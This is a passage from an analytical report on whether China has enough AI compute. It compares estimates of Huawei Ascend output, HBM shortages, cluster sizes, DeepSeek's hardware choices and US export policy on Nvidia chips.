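The White House considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to a press report quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). A high estimate makes the sales look less harmful, because China would have many chips even without them.

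### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that number. Patel and colleagues had predicted a fall because they assumed that chips for advanced AI needed HBM. Huawei avoided part of the HBM shortage by designing the 950PR to work without it. Epoch AI thinks this chip uses LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

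| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 910C figure is higher than the 280,000 calculated above because Epoch AI assumes smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. Only 16 percent of that year's chips would contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI says the exact mix is uncertain.

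Recent news suggests that even this share may be too high. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 the company planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend, so this production cannot add to Huawei's output before 2027. In late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). If Huawei finishes none of this year's 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, its total for the year will be about 1.26 million.

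Prices also point to a shortage. By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). That is almost twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed. At the higher price, the 950DT no longer matches Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, although Huawei's price includes some other components. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

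Huawei now sells HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer, according to Downing. The memory could be from small early batches made in China, or it could be old stock or smuggled goods. As with the 910C, outsiders may not find out until someone takes the chips apart.

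## Whether China has enough compute to train frontier models

Harithas thinks China needs only enough chips for one leading laboratory, not as many as the United States. In his January CSIS paper, he compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs a sufficient arsenal rather than an equal one.

Harithas thought China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, since it had several million. By his figures, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and the American company xAI was using about 100,000 in Memphis for one of the largest runs of the time. He thought China could later match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000, or even 1 million, if Beijing directed enough chips to one place. But he expected a frontier model to need millions of GPUs by 2030. In his view, a "scrappy patchwork" of smuggled chips, Nvidia's reduced-performance chips and Ascends could not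 supply that many, and the contest would then depend on industrial output.

### The two countries' totals

Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.31 million accelerators at the end of 2025. AI labs and large cloud companies would hold 13.26 million and other data centre operators 1.05 million. His Chinese total has three parts:

- 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold before the ban of October 2023
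- 1.9 million H20s and B20s, later Nvidia models for the Chinese market
- 1.9 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs

These add up to 4.59 million, and Harithas gives 4.6 million in his introduction. But he gives 4.8 million in the heading above the list, and the American lead he reports of 9.5 million chips fits only the higher figure. He does not explain the extra 200,000.

He left out smuggled chips, which he considered too hard to count, and chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. The rented chips may be a large omission. His February CSIS paper says that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

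Chip counts also hide how much chips differ in speed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. It also converts these totals into H100-equivalents, which measure rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The average Huawei chip is worth about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip almost four. These ratings don't account for memory, networks or software.

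The table below converts Harithas's Chinese total in the same way. The arithmetic is this report's, not his or Epoch AI's. It uses 16-bit ratings and treats an A800 as an A100 and an H800 as an H100. For the H20 and B20, it uses the highest speed that US rules allowed without a licence. Under those rules, a chip's speed in teraFLOPS multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits had to be below 4,800, which limited it to less than 300 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers.

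| Chips in Harithas's count | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.32 to 1 | 250,000 to 790,000 |
| H20 and B20 | 1.9 million | At most 0.30 | At most 580,000 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 0.40 to 0.76 | 770,000 to 1.44 million |

The 4.59 million chips Harithas counts therefore had the rated computing power of at most 2.8 million H100s. SemiAnalysis's later figures for Ascend shipments come to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the maximum to 2.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Excluding smuggled and rented chips, China's share was probably no more than about a tenth.

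Harithas also made a comparison that exaggerates the American lead. He calculated that five American AI companies had 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024, with a combined speed of 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is a million teraFLOPS). That is about 30 times the 300 exaflops that China wanted its national computing network to reach by 2025. But he used his inflated figure of 4,000 teraFLOPS for the H100. The Chinese target is for 32-bit numbers, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025). Using the H100's 16-bit rating reduces the American figure to about 2,190 exaflops, or about seven times the target. The H100 is even slower on 32-bit numbers, so comparing both at 32 bits would give a lower ratio.

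### Whether one laboratory could get enough chips

Even if China has enough chips for a large cluster, they may be hard to use together. In ordinary training, each chip does part of the work, and the chips combine their results before starting the next step, so the slowest chip or connection limits the speed of the whole run. H800s, H20s and Ascends run at different speeds, and the Ascends need different software. Many of the chips also belong to competing companies. Harithas names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as buyers of the A800 and H800.

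He suggests two ways around this. One is the national network, which pools computing power from across the country, though this helps customers find spare capacity more than it helps anyone train one large model. The other is to train models across several data centres, and he cites reports that Chinese developers were doing so. He says this would need a breakthrough in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips keep working without waiting for each other's results.

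Harithas gives two different sizes for xAI's Memphis cluster, which he uses as a benchmark. In January, he put it at 100,000 H100s. In February, he described 100,000 H100s as three times its capacity, which would make it about 33,000. Data from Epoch AI support the January figure. The site, called Colossus 1, grew from 25,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 100,000 in early September, and had reached 200,000 by the time his February paper appeared.

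Since then, the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months. The best-documented Chinese site that uses Ascend chips is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images, the cooling equipment they show, and company statements. The table's figures for 2028 are projections.

| Date | Largest site worldwide | H100-equivalents | Site in China | H100-equivalents |
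|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Amazon's New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | 470,000 | Alibaba's Zhangbei | 130,000 |
| August 2026 | Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | Huawei's Horinger | 81,000 |
| Early 2028 | Meta's Hyperion | 3.7 million | Huawei's Horinger | 141,000 |

Harithas wrote that China could probably build a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the Zhangbei site passed that size a year later. But American sites had passed 300,000 by the middle of 2025, and Chinese sites have not kept up. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, count Horinger among China's largest AI sites, though it has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

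A larger cluster could exist without outsiders knowing. Harithas expected China to hide clusters in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, and Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The largest cluster open to a Chinese laboratory may be abroad. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Malaysia at 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than twice that of Zhangbei. Epoch AI doesn't name the site's users, but Harithas reported in February 2025 that ByteDance was leasing much of the capacity DayOne was adding. The US government could restrict such rentals, so China can rely on them less than on chips at home.

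In principle, China could still do what Harithas described. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to the maximum for 2025 gives about 3 million H100-equivalents. Matching Colossus 2 would take more than a third of that total, including many chips poorly suited to training. Huawei's entire Ascend output this year would not be enough on its own.

Concentrating so many chips would also leave fewer for everyone else. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, as Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Harithas had predicted that China would keep its chips for itself, but the shortage also means that a state-backed training cluster would take chips from companies that need them to serve customers.

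### Training on Ascend chips

Serving a model is easier to spread over weak chips than training one. A company can run many copies of a finished model on separate groups of chips, and a fault in one group doesn't stop the others. In training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. So the good results Huawei's engineers got serving DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips are weak evidence of how the chips would perform in large training runs.

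The best-known attempt at a large training run on Ascend chips was DeepSeek's effort to train its R2 model in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says in *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* that there have been many reports of DeepSeek training on Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its technical reports. If it does use them, the stage of training matters a great deal. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, usually takes most of the compute, while post-training, which adjusts the model's behaviour afterwards, can need far fewer chips. In June, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained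 DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have the combined rated computing power of about 760 H100s (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026).

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If these were as fast as the 910C, they would equal 38,000 H100s, with nearly five times the computing power of the 25,000 older A100s that Harithas says were used to train GPT-4. A successful run of that size would show that Chinese chips can train large models, though with a small fraction of the computing power that the largest American sites now have. It would not necessarily reveal much about Ascend, because Huawei is only one of several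 Chinese suppliers.

Few developers say which chips they used. Hugging Face found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, whose training documents mention Ascend. At least 40 percent of the leading models came with no indication of their hardware. Ascend may therefore have been used in training more than the documents suggest, especially since using it can carry legal risks outside China.

DeepSeek, however, plans to use its next large order of Huawei chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The chips would have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, roughly what Horinger has now, and would take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make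 in 2026. DeepSeek still trains mainly on Nvidia chips, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek，将采购16万颗华为AI芯片* (2026).

This fits what Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025. They thought Chinese developers would prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years, but could use Chinese ones at extra cost if they had to.

Shan and Patel (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026) expect a faster change. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries, and they think the company will rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They call Huawei's software mature, while Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. Their forecast could come true even if Ascend isn't ready for frontier training, because DeepSeek could move most of its work to Huawei by shifting only inference.

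### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia chips made up 59 percent of Harithas's total for China, so the mix of chips he described depended on continued Nvidia sales. The US government now formally allows sales of both the H20 and the much stronger H200. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 3 million of them would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output.

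Sales on that scale looked unlikely by the spring of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the export conditions require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, but Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, so a company can't use the chips anywhere without breaking one of the two rules. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market and was not counting on any revenue from it.

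Beijing has turned down some of the best chips on offer, apparently to protect demand for Chinese ones, whereas Harithas assumed it would acquire whatever chips it could. Turning them down may help Huawei in the long run, but it makes a large training cluster harder to build now.

### The limit Harithas expected in 2030

Two or three years before 2030, training runs will probably reach the scale Harithas had in mind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in late 2025, estimated that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends continued. Two American sites, QTS's Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, are due to have more than that by early 2028.

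China also needs more chips than the United States to reach the same computing power, which Harithas's limit does not show because he set it in GPUs. American companies can reach 2.5 million H100-equivalents with about 1.1 million of Nvidia's B200s, or fewer of its newer chips. A Chinese laboratory would need 3.3 million Ascend 910Cs or about 5 million 950DTs.

Chris McGuire and Epoch AI both expect China's shortage to last. McGuire argued in the CFR report that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. TrendForce, summarising the report, puts Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, on assumptions that favour Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's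 output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach about 11 percent.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would be enough for a training run using several million. The limit on compute could therefore be tightest in the late 2020s and start to ease around the time Harithas expected it to begin. But American training runs will also have grown by then, and the optimistic case requires Chinese memory makers to increase their HBM capacity 18-fold in four years.

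Other analysts put more weight on efficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that open models needing less compute are increasingly used, and that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Harithas named efficient algorithms as one way China could work around its limited compute. He argued that today's models need so much compute partly because researchers designed them around GPUs, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the chip controls matter less. After DeepSeek's success, he wrote that "scarcity breeds optimization", but he thought China still lacked the compute to run models on a large scale.

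The main objection to relying on efficiency is that American laboratories can adopt the same methods, especially when Chinese developers publish them, and apply them on far more chips. Harithas's test was whether one Chinese laboratory could match American capabilities, which requires efficiency gains that its rivals cannot copy. Efficiency would be enough if China only had to reach a certain level of capability, as his comparison with nuclear deterrence implies.
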